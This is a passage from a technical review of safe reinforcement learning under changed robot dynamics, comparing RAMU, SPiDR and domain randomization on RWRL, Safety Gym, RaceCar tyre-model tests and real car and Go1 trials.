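
| Robot and parameter | Training values | Range of test values |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, hinge damping | 0, 0.005, 0.01 | 0.0025–0.035 |
| Cart-pole, slider damping | 0.001, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0–2.6 |
| Cart-pole, pole mass | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.05–0.8 |
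| Quadruped, shin length | 0.25, 0.625, 0.70 | 0.85–1.2 |
| Walker, thigh length | 0.225, 0.20, 0.17 | 0.148–0.21 |
| Walker, torso length | 0.3, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.42–0.57 |

Of the 55 test values, 39 lie outside the range of the training values, including every test value for the quadruped's shins and the walker's torso. Most of the tests therefore go beyond the dynamics that a robust method trained on the training values is designed to handle.

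All agents acted only in the default simulator. After each step, the robust agents also calculated where the same action would have led under the other two training values, and they learned from the worst of the three outcomes. Some versions did this for cost, some for reward, and some for both.

The limit caps the average cost per step. It is 0.115 for the cart-pole, so the pole may turn too fast near its balance point in up to 115 of an episode's 1,000 steps. The walker's limit is 0.1. The quadruped's is 0.7, which permits joint-angle violations in up to 70% of an episode's steps if each violating step has a cost of 1. Mankowitz and colleagues chose limits that an agent could meet while solving the task, so meeting a limit doesn't necessarily mean that the robot moved safely in the ordinary sense.

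They report the *overshoot*, which is the average cost per step minus the limit, or zero if the policy is within the limit. These are the averages over all the test values:

| Worst case used for | Reward, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Reward, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
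| Reward and cost | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Training for the worst-case reward alone barely helped agents satisfy the constraint. An agent can learn to keep walking with longer legs and still swing its joints too fast, so robust training must also cover the worst-case cost. Training for the worst-case cost reduced the overshoot by roughly 40%, and training for the worst case of both cost and reward also gave the highest reward. Safety and reward improved together, probably because the non-robust agents also did the task badly once the physics had changed.

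Even the best agents had an average overshoot of 0.10, or about 100 steps per episode beyond the limit. This average doesn't show how often the agents stayed within the limit, because an overshoot of 0.10 at every test value averages the same as 0.20 at half of them and none at the rest. Mankowitz and colleagues don't report the share of test values at which each policy was safe.

In one of their closer studies, Mankowitz and colleagues varied the walker's thigh length and tracked the adjustable penalty that constrained algorithms use. For agents that did not use the worst-case cost, the penalty quickly fell to zero because their policies met the limit on the nominal model and seemed not to need it. Those policies then broke the limit at an unseen thigh length. Agents that used the worst-case cost kept a positive penalty and stayed within the limit, but their cost was so far below it that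 the researchers suggest they may have been overly cautious.

### RAMU and the share of safe policies

Queeney and Benosman did report how often the cost stayed within the limit. They tested RAMU on five RWRL tasks: cart-pole swing-up, and walking and running with both the walker and the quadruped. Each step that violates the constraint has a cost of 1, and the budget is 100 over an episode of 1,000 steps. The budget must apply to the undiscounted cost, because with their discount factor of 0.99 the discounted cost could never exceed 100 and every policy would pass.

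For each task, they also tried four levels of constraint strictness and picked the strictest at which an ordinary safe RL agent matched the reward of an unconstrained agent, or came closest to matching it. A failure under changed physics is therefore unlikely to mean that the limit was unreasonable from the start.

Each robot's test range is centred on its training value. The pole's length ranges from 0.75 to 1.25 (trained at 1), the walker's torso length from 0.10 to 0.50 (trained at 0.30), and the quadruped's torso density from 500 to 1,500 (trained at 1,000). Each method produced five policies per task, and each policy ran ten times at each test value.

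The standard safe RL agent used CRPO. RAMU used the same algorithm with five altered versions of every recorded transition, and gave about 46% of the weight to the worst version and 6% to the best. Equal weights would give each version 20%. The other baselines were RAMU with equal weights, domain randomization, and an adversary that controlled 5% of the agent's actions during training to raise its safety cost.

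| Training method | Policies within budget | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RL on the nominal model | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RAMU, weighted to the worst | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| RAMU, plain average | 74% | 1.05 | 0.67 |
| Domain randomization of the tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization of another parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

The percentages cover every combination of policy and test value, and reward and cost are relative to plain safe RL. No method kept every policy within budget, and RAMU and the adversary exceeded the budget in about one case in five.

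The two rows for domain randomization differ in which parameter training varied. In one, training varied the same parameter as the test, over the middle half of the test range. In the other, training varied the pole's mass when the test changed its length, or ground friction when the test changed the torso. This second version was safe in 55% of cases, barely better than no randomization. Randomization helped when it varied the parameter that changed in the test, but a designer with a real robot may not know which parameter will change.

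RAMU was not given this information and still did about as well as the correct guess. It was at least as safe as both versions of domain randomization on four of the five tasks. The adversary did better than RAMU on the two quadruped tasks and worse on the other three, although the adversary's agents earned less reward on the two running tasks. When Queeney and Benosman let the altered moves differ more from the recorded ones, RAMU's policies became safer but earned less reward.

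The percentages depend on the width of the test range. An agent trained at a pole length of 1.0 will usually do well near 1.0, so a narrower range would probably have given plain safe RL a better score than 51%. The experiment also has no agent trained separately at each test value. Some of the remaining failures may have occurred under physics where no policy could have met the budget.

### Safety Gym's robots, obstacles and costs

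RWRL's limits mostly protect the robot's own body, while Safety Gym's costs come from objects around the robot. Ray and colleagues provided three robots: Point, a simple body that drives forwards and backwards and turns; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each can do three tasks: reach a series of goals, push a box to them, or press the right buttons.

The main obstacles are:

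- **Hazards:** marked areas that the robot can enter, but at a cost.
- **Vases:** fragile objects, with a cost for touching or moving them.
- **Pillars:** large fixed cylinders, with a cost for contact.
- **Gremlins:** objects that move around and can run into the robot.

The original Safety Gym suite changes the layout between episodes but keeps the robot's mass, damping and motors fixed. A trained agent can therefore handle unfamiliar layouts, but it has learned the dynamics of only one robot, including how far that robot slides after the motor stops. This makes the suite a good test of adapting to new layouts, but it doesn't test adapting to new dynamics.

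Like RWRL, the suite is dated. It depends on mujoco-py, which connects Python to the MuJoCo physics engine and was no longer supported after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor that uses MuJoCo directly and installs with a single command. It keeps the three robots, the three tasks and the obstacles, and adds an ant, a racing car (unrelated to the RaceCar benchmark), and tasks with speed limits, several agents or only camera images as observations. A companion library contains 16 safe RL algorithms.

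Ji and colleagues don't list a test under changed physics among their main improvements, but they did adjust the physical models of Point and Car to stop them from oscillating too much. Each robot therefore has different dynamics in Safety Gym and its successor. Costs measured on Safety Gym's Point aren't directly comparable with costs measured on the successor's Point, and moving a trained policy from one to the other would be a small dynamics shift.

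### PointGoal2 with a robot that is harder to stop

As and colleagues turned one Safety Gym task, PointGoal2, into a transfer test. The Point robot drives to a goal among hazards and vases, and a new goal appears each time it arrives. The researchers rewrote the task for MJX, a version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics cards, and left the other Safety Gym tasks for later work.

The reward at each step is the distance the robot has moved closer to the goal, plus 1 if it is within 0.3 units of the goal. A robot that starts 2 units away and drives to the edge of that zone earns 1.7 for the distance and 1 for arriving. The cost adds 1 for each condition that holds: the robot is touching a vase, a vase is moving at a speed of at least 0.05 after a collision, or the robot is within 0.2 units of a hazard's centre.

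A vase adds cost for as long as it moves, so a hard knock adds more cost than a light touch. The same route can therefore have a different cost if the robot arrives a little faster or stops a little later. As and colleagues create such differences by testing the robot under physics not used in training. The table compares their parameter ranges with those for the cart-pole task, where they took the same approach.

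| Task | Parameter | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | Damping of straight motion | Default | ×0.6 to ×1.0 |
| PointGoal2 | Damping of turning | Default | ×0.7 to ×1.0 |
| PointGoal2 | Mass | Default | ×1.0 to ×1.05 |
| PointGoal2 | Strength of drive motor | −0.2 to +0.2 | 0 to +0.1 |
| PointGoal2 | Strength of turning motor | −0.1 to +0.1 | 0 to +0.05 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | Pole length | Default | −0.25 to +0.25 |
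| Cart-pole swing-up | Motor strength | 0 to +5 | 0 to +5 |

To estimate the effect, suppose that damping is the main force slowing the Point robot and equals $b$ times its speed. Under a constant push $F$, the robot's speed levels off at $F/b$. If the push stops at speed $v$, a robot of mass $m$ coasts $mv/b$. With the lowest damping in the test, $0.6b$, the top speed is $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$ times as high. With the highest mass, $1.05m$, as well, the robot coasts $1.05/0.6 = 1.75$ times as far from any given speed, and about 2.9 times as far from its top speed.

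If the training robot coasted 0.1 units from top speed, this one would coast 0.29. The extra distance is almost the radius of a hazard. The robot can brake by reversing its motor, but this helps only if the policy starts braking early enough.

The PointGoal2 test is also one-sided, since the robot never has more damping or less mass than in training. The pole can be longer or shorter than in training, so some cart-poles may be easier to control than the training one and offset the harder ones in an average. Errors are less likely to cancel in this way in PointGoal2.

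### Why a parameter left out of training imitates an unknown

An engineer who randomizes a simulator's motors but overlooks damping produces the same training data as the researchers, who deliberately hold damping fixed. The agent's lack of training on varied damping is therefore realistic, even though the researchers know about the missing parameter.

This set-up is hard for SPiDR, whose penalty depends on how much predictions differ across an ensemble of simulators. In the cart-pole task, the simulators differ only in motor strength. The force on the cart is the agent's push multiplied by that strength, so the predictions differ more when the agent pushes harder. Over one short step, halving the push roughly halves the spread of the predictions and cuts their variance to a quarter. When the agent doesn't push, the predictions match and the penalty is zero, however wrong the simulators'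 pole length is.

The penalty thus mostly discourages hard pushes. That could help when the pole is the wrong length, because gentler pushes tend to keep the cart nearer the middle of its track. But it would do little about an error that appears while the cart is coasting. If SPiDR passes the test, it must be because a parameter varied in training matters in some of the same situations as the hidden parameter.

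This limits how far a passing result generalizes to other machines. As and colleagues chose both the varied parameters and the hidden ones, and with different choices the two might overlap less. They varied motor strength in every RWRL task and in PointGoal2, so the disagreement in these tests comes from much the same source. They also chose the size of the shift. PointGoal2 has no physical counterpart, so no measurement can establish whether losing 40% of the damping is a typical simulator error or an extreme one.

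### Which policies met the budget

As and colleagues compared SPiDR with nominal-model training, domain randomization and RAMU on RaceCar, PointGoal2 and four RWRL tasks. They trained each method with five random seeds. Their main learning algorithm was SAC, which reuses stored experience, and they enforced the budget with either CRPO or an adjustable penalty.

SPiDR met the budget on every task, while nominal training and domain randomization always exceeded it. As and colleagues describe RAMU and SPiDR as comparable on the four RWRL tasks, but they don't discuss RAMU's PointGoal2 result separately. RAMU's RWRL results are impressive given that it trained only on the nominal model, while SPiDR used simulators with a range of motor strengths.

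These results seem to disagree with the RAMU paper, in which even plain safe RL was within budget in 51% of cases, because the two papers use different measures. Queeney and Benosman count the policies that meet the budget at each test value, whereas As and colleagues draw test parameters at random and report an average cost. A policy with costs of 60, 60, 60 and 300 in four test environments meets a budget of 100 in three of them, but its average cost of 120 exceeds the budget.

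A policy can also pass on average while exceeding the budget in one environment. Costs of 20, 20, 20 and 200 average 65, which is within the budget, but the last cost is twice the budget. SPiDR's success on average therefore doesn't rule out violations with particular poles or robots. The share of settings in which SPiDR stays within the budget would help to show whether these occur.

As and colleagues measure the loss of reward by dividing each policy's reward by the best they could obtain on the test physics. This is a better comparison than the reward of an unsafe baseline, which may be high because the agent ignores the limit. By this measure, they call SPiDR competitive with the best policy on the humanoid, quadruped and walker tasks. They don't list the cart-pole or PointGoal2, so caution probably reduced reward more there. They describe the overall loss as not significant, but report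 it in graphs rather than as percentages.

### How much cost the simulators missed

In these experiments, As and colleagues also found that domain randomization underestimated the true constraint cost more than SPiDR did on all six tasks, including RaceCar.

This helps explain how SPiDR stays within budget. The penalty uses up some of the budget during training, which creates slack, but slack alone would not change the underestimation. The measurement suggests that the penalty also steers the agent towards states and actions where the simulator is more accurate, as intended.

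As and colleagues then checked whether the penalty was large enough by comparing its average along the policy's path, $\lambda v$, with the absolute difference between training and test cost. The penalty was larger on all six tasks, but only just on the humanoid. They link that narrow margin to the humanoid's good result, since the agent gave up little reward to unnecessary caution. However, a somewhat larger shift might have pushed the cost difference above the penalty.

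SPiDR's safety theorem assumes that the penalty covers the mismatch at every state and action, while this check compares overall averages for policies that have already been trained. Covering the average is enough to protect those policies in those tests, but it doesn't establish that the penalty would cover the gap for another policy. The check is also impossible to run before deployment, because it requires the cost on the true system.

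### Ensemble size and the strength of the penalty

As and colleagues tested SPiDR with ensembles of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 simulators on the walker, quadruped and humanoid tasks. With 8 or more simulators, the policies stayed within budget on all three tasks. Larger ensembles hardly changed the reward. With up to 32 simulators, training took only slightly longer than plain domain randomization.

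With an ensemble of one, the variance is always zero and SPiDR reduces to domain randomization. Eight members may be enough because the variance of $n$ random draws, when computed by dividing by $n$, is on average $(n-1)/n$ of the true variance. That is half the true value for $n=2$ and seven eighths for $n=8$, so going from 8 to 128 members raises the average penalty by only about 13%. Individual estimates are still noisy with eight members, but a policy's total cost adds up hundreds of them, which evens out much of the noise.

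The multiplier $\lambda$ needs to be chosen more carefully. On the cart-pole balancing task, As and colleagues tried nine values from 0 to 0.95 and three widths for the range of motor strengths, printed as 350, 400 and 500. A $\lambda$ of 0.6 kept the policy within budget at every width but lost some reward.

Part of this stability comes from the method itself. The variance of a uniform distribution grows with the square of its width, so widening the range from 350 to 500 roughly doubles it. If the predicted state changes in proportion to motor strength, the penalty also roughly doubles without any change in $\lambda$. This adjustment works when the designer knows the range should be wider, but it doesn't respond to an error in a parameter that the ensemble holds fixed.

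The value 0.6 is specific to this task, because $v$ depends on the units and scale of the state. As and colleagues suggest estimating the typical size of $v$ in simulation, then choosing $\lambda$ so that the penalty is about as large as the ordinary cost of a violation. This gives only a starting point. They identified 0.6 as a good value by looking at costs under the test dynamics, which a team preparing its first deployment would not have.

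### Other learning algorithms and camera images

To test SPiDR with other learning algorithms, As and colleagues combined it with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns from fresh experience instead of stored data, and with Sauté RL, a different way to enforce a cost budget. Sauté RL adds a running total of the cost to the state and penalises the agent's reward once the total exceeds the budget. It is designed to keep nearly every run within budget, which is stricter than limiting the average cost.

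On the cart-pole balancing task, PPO with Sauté RL broke the limit when $\lambda$ was 0, which is plain domain randomization. As and colleagues also tried $\lambda$ values of 0.001, 0.01 and 1, and report that the policy met the limit when $\lambda$ was above 0.01, with a minor drop in reward.

Under Sauté RL, the policy's input includes how much of the budget it has used, so in principle it can become more careful when costs accumulate faster than expected. This feedback did not prevent the failure at zero, possibly because the agent learned how to preserve its remaining budget under the training physics, and the same cautious actions may have different results under the test physics.

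As and colleagues also replaced the cart-pole agent's exact measurements with camera images. The agent received three consecutive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels, since a single image can't show how fast the pole is moving. The penalty still used the simulator's exact state, which is available during training but not needed afterwards. The image-based policy stayed within its budget under the changed pole length. Training for a million steps took about 33 minutes with SPiDR and 30 without it.

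This problem is harder in one respect, because the policy has to infer velocity from images. The training and test images came from the same kind of simulated camera, without the visual errors a real camera would add, such as glare or a slightly different viewing angle, so the experiment still isolates the change in dynamics.

### Transfer that continues with learning

Zubia and colleagues also tested policies under changed dynamics, but in their form of transfer, a guide protects a student that is still learning in the new environment. They report that the resulting policies were robust to changes in dynamics and safe after the transfer.

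As in the other experiments, preparing for different dynamics beforehand made transfer safer. Further comparison is limited because SPiDR and RAMU deploy a finished policy, so their tests measure only that policy's cost. A student still makes mistakes after transfer, so the harm includes the cost of its early runs, which could be high even if its final cost is low.

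## RaceCar: training and testing on different equations of motion

In RaceCar, As and colleagues train the agent on a car model without tyre forces and test it on one that has them. It is the only one of the three benchmarks with a structural mismatch, so the simulated evidence on structural mismatch comes from one task and one pair of models.

### A goal, three obstacles and an arena

A small car has to reach a fixed goal in a rectangular arena with three round obstacles. Its action consists of a steering command and a throttle command. The reward at step $t$ is the same as in PointGoal2, with two extra terms that discourage large and abrupt actions:

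$$r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t + \mathbb 1[d_t \le 0.3] - \lambda_c\|a_t\| - \lambda_l\|a_t - a_{t-1}\|^2,$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the goal and $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

This reward favours reaching the goal quickly, because the car receives 1 for every step it spends near the goal. Arriving ten steps sooner can increase the total reward by as much as 10.

The cost is

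$$c_t = \sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathbb 1[\|x_t-p_i\|<\rho_i]\,E_t + \mathbb 1[x_t\notin\mathcal V],$$

where $x_t$ is the car's position, $p_i$ and $\rho_i$ are the centre and radius of obstacle $i$, $\mathcal V$ is the arena, and $E_t$ is the car's kinetic energy. As and colleagues chose kinetic energy to imitate a plastic collision, in which the car doesn't bounce off.

The cost of a collision is the car's kinetic energy, half its mass times the square of its speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the cost. With energy in joules, a 2 kg car inside an obstacle incurs a cost of 1 per step at 1 m/s, 4 at 2 m/s and 16 at 4 m/s. Leaving the arena incurs a cost of 1 per step at any speed.

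Doubling the car's speed quadruples the cost of each step in an obstacle but only doubles the total cost of driving straight through, because the car crosses in half as many steps. This assumes that the simulator adds no force to stop the car at an obstacle, since neither car model includes one.

### A training model whose wheels never slip

As and colleagues call the training model "semi-kinematic" and explain only that it leaves out tyre-ground interaction. They refer to Kabzan and colleagues' *AMZ Driverless* (2019) for the test model's equations. That paper describes a full-size driverless racing car and includes both a kinematic and a dynamic model. Both are *bicycle models*, which treat the two front wheels as one wheel and the two rear wheels as another.

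"Semi-kinematic" most likely refers to the kinematic model in that paper, which has a motor force but no tyre forces and uses the same state variables as the dynamic model. *Adaptive Planning and Control with Time-Varying Tire Models for Autonomous Racing* (2023) calls a similar hybrid "extended kinematic".

The state consists of the car's position $(X,Y)$, heading $\varphi$, forward speed $v_x$, sideways speed $v_y$ and turning rate $r$. With a dot for rate of change, both models share the equations

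$$\dot X = v_x\cos\varphi - v_y\sin\varphi,\qquad \dot Y = v_x\sin\varphi + v_y\cos\varphi,\qquad \dot\varphi = r.$$

The kinematic model adds

$$\dot v_x = \frac{F_x}{m},\qquad r = \frac{v_x\tan\delta}{l_F+l_R},\qquad v_y = l_R\,r,$$

where $F_x$ is the driving force, $m$ the mass, $\delta$ the steering angle, and $l_F$ and $l_R$ the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles. *AMZ Driverless* differentiates the last two equations to get accelerations. As printed, its equation for $\dot r$ contains an extra factor of $l_R$ that the derivation doesn't produce. Anyone copying that equation for a small car with $l_R = 0.15$ m would get changes in turning rate of only 15% of the correct size.

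At a steady speed, the rear wheel follows a circle of radius $v_x/r = (l_F+l_R)/\tan\delta$, which does not depend on speed. A car with 0.3 m between its axles and its front wheel turned by about 17° drives in a circle of 1 m radius at either 1 m/s or 100 m/s.

### Slip angles and tyre forces

In the dynamic model, the car turns only if its tyres push it sideways. Writing $F_F$ and $F_R$ for the sideways forces on the front and rear tyres, and $I_z$ for the car's resistance to being spun, the accelerations are

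$$\dot v_x = \frac{F_x - F_F\sin\delta}{m} + v_y r,\qquad \dot v_y = \frac{F_R + F_F\cos\delta}{m} - v_x r,$$

$$\dot r = \frac{l_F F_F\cos\delta - l_R F_R}{I_z}.$$

*AMZ Driverless* also includes a turning effect from the racing car's four separately controlled motors, which these equations omit.

Each tyre's force depends on its *slip angle*, the angle between the direction in which the wheel points and the direction in which it travels:

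$$\alpha_F = \delta - \arctan\frac{v_y + l_F r}{v_x},\qquad \alpha_R = -\arctan\frac{v_y - l_R r}{v_x}.$$

The original has the opposite signs, which work only if one of the tyre coefficients below is negative. The force follows a simplified version of the Pacejka tyre curve:

$$F = D\sin\big(C\arctan(B\alpha)\big).$$

$D$ is the largest sideways force the tyre can produce, while $B$ and $C$ set the shape of the curve. With $B=10$ and $C=1.5$, for example, the force is 64% of $D$ at a slip angle of about 3° and reaches its maximum at about 10°. By 29° it has fallen to 88% of $D$, so a driver who turns the wheel further once the tyres are sliding gets less grip. *Contextual Tuning of Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Racing* (2021) notes that the coefficients depend on the friction between tyre and road as well as on the car.

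Substituting the kinematic model's $r$ and $v_y$ into the slip angle formulas gives zero for both wheels. Zero slip means no sideways force on this curve, but the kinematic car still turns because the model in effect assumes that the ground supplies whatever force the turn needs. *BayesRace* (2020) notes that such a model doesn't reflect a car's actual motion in fast corners and is considered unsuitable for model-based control in autonomous racing.

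The dynamic model, by contrast, fails when the car is almost stationary, because its slip angles divide by $v_x$ and become ill-defined. *AMZ Driverless* therefore uses the kinematic model below 3 m/s, the dynamic model above 5 m/s, and a weighted mixture in between. Those speeds suit a full-size car, but a small car tested with the same settings would be modelled without tyre forces below 3 m/s. So the size of the shift in RaceCar depends on where the mixture starts, which As and colleagues give only in their code.

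The test model also has more detailed motor dynamics than the training model, so RaceCar changes two parts of the car at once. The published results don't separate the effects of the two changes.

### From a tight bend to a collision

To go round a bend of radius $R$ at speed $v$, a car needs a sideways acceleration of $v^2/R$. With a friction coefficient of $\mu$, its tyres can supply at most $\mu g$, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². The tyres therefore hold up to a speed of $\sqrt{\mu g R}$, which is about 2.8 m/s for $R=1$ m and $\mu=0.8$.

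If the driver steers for a 1 m circle, the two models give roughly these results:

| Speed | Radius in the kinematic model | Smallest radius with tyre grip of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 1.0 m | 1.0 m (limited by steering) |
| 2 m/s | 1.0 m | 1.0 m (limited by steering) |
| 3 m/s | 1.0 m | 1.15 m |
| 4 m/s | 1.0 m | 2.04 m |
| 5 m/s | 1.0 m | 3.19 m |

Suppose the car is travelling at 4 m/s when it starts to turn left, and an obstacle of radius 0.3 m has its centre 1.5 m ahead and 0.6 m to the left. On the kinematic model's circle of radius 1 m, the car turns in front of the obstacle and clears it by 25 cm. On the circle of radius 2.04 m, the car hits the obstacle, because its path runs within 4 cm of the obstacle's centre.

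This manoeuvre has zero cost in simulation, so training gives the agent no reason to avoid it, and its speed earns more reward. On the test model, the 2 kg car incurs a cost of 16 for every step inside the obstacle. At 30 steps per second and constant speed, it spends four or five steps there, for a total cost of about 70.

A real tyre could have less grip in a bend than the test car's model gives it. *AMZ Driverless* describes a tyre's grip as shared between braking and cornering, so braking in a bend leaves less grip for turning. The dynamic model leaves this out, and the racing car's controller handles it with a separate constraint. Unless As and colleagues added a similar limit, their test car can brake hard and corner at full grip at the same time.

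### Only SPiDR met the limit

On RaceCar, only SPiDR met the limit, while nominal training, domain randomization and RAMU all exceeded it. As and colleagues also report that SPiDR did significantly better than RAMU overall and came reasonably close to the best performance available on the test model.

The last comparison shows that it was possible to drive the test car well and safely, so an impossible budget doesn't explain the other methods' failures. Domain randomization, which is SPiDR without the penalty, was unsafe, and adding the penalty made it safe.

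RAMU's failure is harder to interpret because it did about as well as SPiDR on the RWRL tasks. Its alterations to the recorded transitions may be too small to represent a car that slides. At 4 m/s in the example, the true sideways acceleration is about half what the kinematic model predicts. But RAMU also trained only on the nominal model, whereas SPiDR trained on many. RaceCar also differs from the RWRL tasks in its goal, its cost and the type of mismatch. Testing RAMU with randomized simulators would help distinguish these explanations.

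### A wider throttle range did not restore safety

To test whether more domain randomization would help, As and colleagues widened the training range of the parameter that controls how fast the car can drive. The default range was 0.4–0.6, and they tried 0.3–0.7, 0.2–0.8 and 0.1–0.9. The policies trained on the wider ranges still violated the constraint on the test model.

All four ranges are centred on 0.5, so widening the range adds as many slow cars as fast ones. If speed is proportional to the parameter, the average kinetic energy in training is only about 20% higher for the widest range than for the narrowest, so the collision cost in training hardly changes. More importantly, the fast cars in the wider range still corner without slipping, which makes driving fast look safer than it is.

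Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) warned in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Bayesian Inference* that randomized simulators often fail to capture the real world. Their experiments used a kinematic car model as the simulator and a model with Pacejka tyres as simulated reality. Even fitting the kinematic model's parameters to data from the tyre model wasn't enough. A baseline that did this predicted the car's motion less well than their own method, which starts from the kinematic model but lets a neural network depart from it.

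Doubling the distance between the axles would correct the kinematic car's turning radius at 4 m/s, from about 1 m to 2 m, but it would also double the radius at 1 m/s, where the original value was right.

As et al. conclude from the throttle experiment that a wider range may improve safety in general, but that pessimism is necessary when safety must be ensured. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it widened the range of only one parameter, which has little to do with grip. Randomizing the steering or the distance between the axles would have produced some cars that turn wide. These cars would model low-speed driving incorrectly, but training on them might have taught the agent to leave more room around obstacles.

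### Why disagreement about throttle could help with slipping

SPiDR's success on RaceCar is surprising at first because none of the training simulators includes tyre forces, so the disagreement that SPiDR penalises can't come from slipping.

The kinematic equations suggest where it might come from. Suppose that the simulators differ only in motor strength $k$, that the driving force is $kT$ minus resistance for a throttle command $T$, and that the time step $\Delta t$ is short. The variance of the predicted next states is then approximately

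$$v(s,a) \approx \Big(\frac{\Delta t\,T}{m}\Big)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(k)\,\Big[1+\frac{\delta^2(1+l_R^2)}{(l_F+l_R)^2}\Big].$$

The first part grows with the square of the throttle command, much as the cart-pole's penalty grows with the push. The bracketed term grows with the steering angle. It is 1 when the car drives straight and about 2 when the small car steers into its 1 m circle. Accelerating in a tight bend, where a car is also likely to slip, therefore incurs about twice the penalty of accelerating on a straight.

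However, the formula does not include the car's speed, so a car that coasts into the bend at 4 m/s incurs no penalty even though it is about to slide. Because $T$ is squared, the formula penalizes hard braking as much as hard acceleration. The penalty can prevent the slide only indirectly, by discouraging the acceleration that builds up speed.

That may well be enough, because the car loses grip rather suddenly. Slowing from 4 m/s to 2 m/s cuts the sideways acceleration needed for the 1 m bend from 16 m/s², twice what the available grip allows, to 4 m/s², half of what it allows. It also cuts the cost of any remaining collision to a quarter. As and colleagues write that on their physical car, SPiDR's policies are more conservative and therefore slower, so they avoid overshooting the target.

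The paper doesn't explain in detail why disagreement among simulators about one effect should protect against another. Its case for using variance is strongest when the true system resembles the simulators, but here the test car can slide and the cars in the training simulators can't.

There are at least three possible explanations for why the penalty works. It may act as a simple speed limit, in which case a direct penalty on throttle or speed would work as well and need no ensemble. It may work because the simulators disagree most in the states where the tyre model differs from them, as the steering term suggests. Or it may mainly address the difference in motor dynamics, which is much closer to what the throttle parameter varies, with the tyres mattering less than they seem to.

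The measurements so far do not distinguish between the three explanations. A slower car would narrow the gap between simulated and test costs under any of them. The average penalty exceeded this gap, but that doesn't distinguish between them either, because a large enough multiplier $\lambda$ makes the penalty exceed any given gap if the simulators' predictions differ at all along the car's path.

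Simple experiments could settle much of this, because both models are software. One could run them from the same states with the same actions and check whether the penalty is high where their predictions differ most. One could also add the tyre forces and the motor dynamics to the test separately, and replace the penalty with a speed penalty of the same average size. If the speed penalty also kept the car within budget, the result would be little evidence that disagreement is a guide to unknown physics.

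### Earlier and later uses of the two models

The tyre model comes from research on controlling racing cars. *Optimization-Based Autonomous Racing of 1:43 Scale RC Cars* (2017) used a bicycle model with simplified Pacejka tyres and identified its coefficients through driving experiments. *AMZ Driverless* extended this work to a full-size car and added the mixture for low speeds. In both cases, the engineers wanted a model accurate enough to drive with and were not interested in training on a less accurate one.

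Rothfuss and colleagues then paired the two models to study the gap between simulation and reality. The agent had to turn the car 180° and park it about 2 m away, which typically makes the car drift. Starting from the kinematic model roughly halved the number of episodes the agent needed, even though that model cannot represent drifting. An inaccurate simulator can thus be a useful starting point when the agent then learns from the target system, which a zero-shot policy does not do.

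As and colleagues kept this pairing and added the obstacles, the cost and the budget. In January 2026, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* reused the RaceCar task with the same cost and semi-kinematic training model, but for an agent that continues to learn after training in simulation. Its theory allows the true next state to differ from the simulator's prediction by up to a given amount, which can depend on the state and action, instead of varying physical parameters. The resulting set of possible dynamics can include a sliding car even if no choice of parameters would produce one. This approach still requires knowing how large the allowance must be in a fast bend, and a single allowance large enough for 4 m/s would be far too cautious at 1 m/s.

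Rothfuss and colleagues report that the tyre model doesn't capture the drifting of their physical car, which has a high-torque motor. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) trained a policy in a simulator that used the equations from *AMZ Driverless*, including tyre and motor dynamics. The policy still overshot its goal on a physical car, which the paper attributes to inaccurate modelling of drifts.

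## Trials on real robots

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled car and a Unitree Go1 quadruped. SPiDR kept both within their cost limits. Policies trained with plain domain randomization met both limits in simulation but exceeded them on the robots. The trials were small, and the researchers used measurements from the robots to choose SPiDR's penalty multiplier, $\lambda$, which complicates their claim of "zero-shot" safety.

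### Measuring cost on a car and a quadruped

The car has the same task as in RaceCar, with real tyres as obstacles. A motion-capture system tracks its position and orientation, and a filter smooths out noise to estimate its speed. The cost of a collision is the car's kinetic energy, which is proportional to the square of its speed, so overestimating speed by 10% raises the cost by 21%.

Real tyres also stop or deflect a car that hits them, whereas the simulated car drives through them and incurs a cost at every step on the way. A real car that stops has no kinetic energy left, so the same mistake can incur a lower cost in reality than in simulation. The limit may therefore have been somewhat easier to meet on the real car, which makes domain randomization's failure there stronger evidence against the method.

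The Go1 has to walk and turn at randomly chosen speeds. Each command lasts 1,000 control steps and then reverses, and every policy received the same sequence of commands. The cost is 1 at any step when a joint is past 75% of its limit in either direction. The legs can hit each other before any joint reaches its limit, so As and colleagues wanted to prevent excessive joint motion. They based the cost on joint angles because the robot measures these reliably.

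Their printed formula multiplies both ends of a joint's range by 0.75, which works as described only if the range includes zero. For a joint that moves between 40° and 120°, the lower threshold would be 30°, which the joint can't reach, so only the upper threshold of 90° would have any effect. The cost also doesn't count falls.

Each method had five training seeds, and each policy had five trials on the car or ten on the Go1. If every seed's policy completed all its trials, each method had 25 runs on the car and 50 on the Go1, but still only five independently trained policies.

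### The unsafe quadruped still walked well

On the Go1, SPiDR and domain randomization lost a similar amount of reward when they moved from simulation to the robot, and they differed little in how well the robot followed commands. Unlike SPiDR, however, domain randomization exceeded its cost limit for the joints by a wide margin.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, warns that a policy can keep succeeding at its task on hardware after the assumption that made it safe has failed. For instance, a robot arm may still put objects in the right place while pressing too hard on them.

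As and colleagues repeated the Go1 trial with PPO instead of SAC. Again, SPiDR met the limit on the robot, while domain randomization met it only in simulation.

They attribute these failures to constraints being underestimated because of the difference in dynamics. This is plausible, although sensor noise and delays may also have contributed.

### Why the slower car scored better

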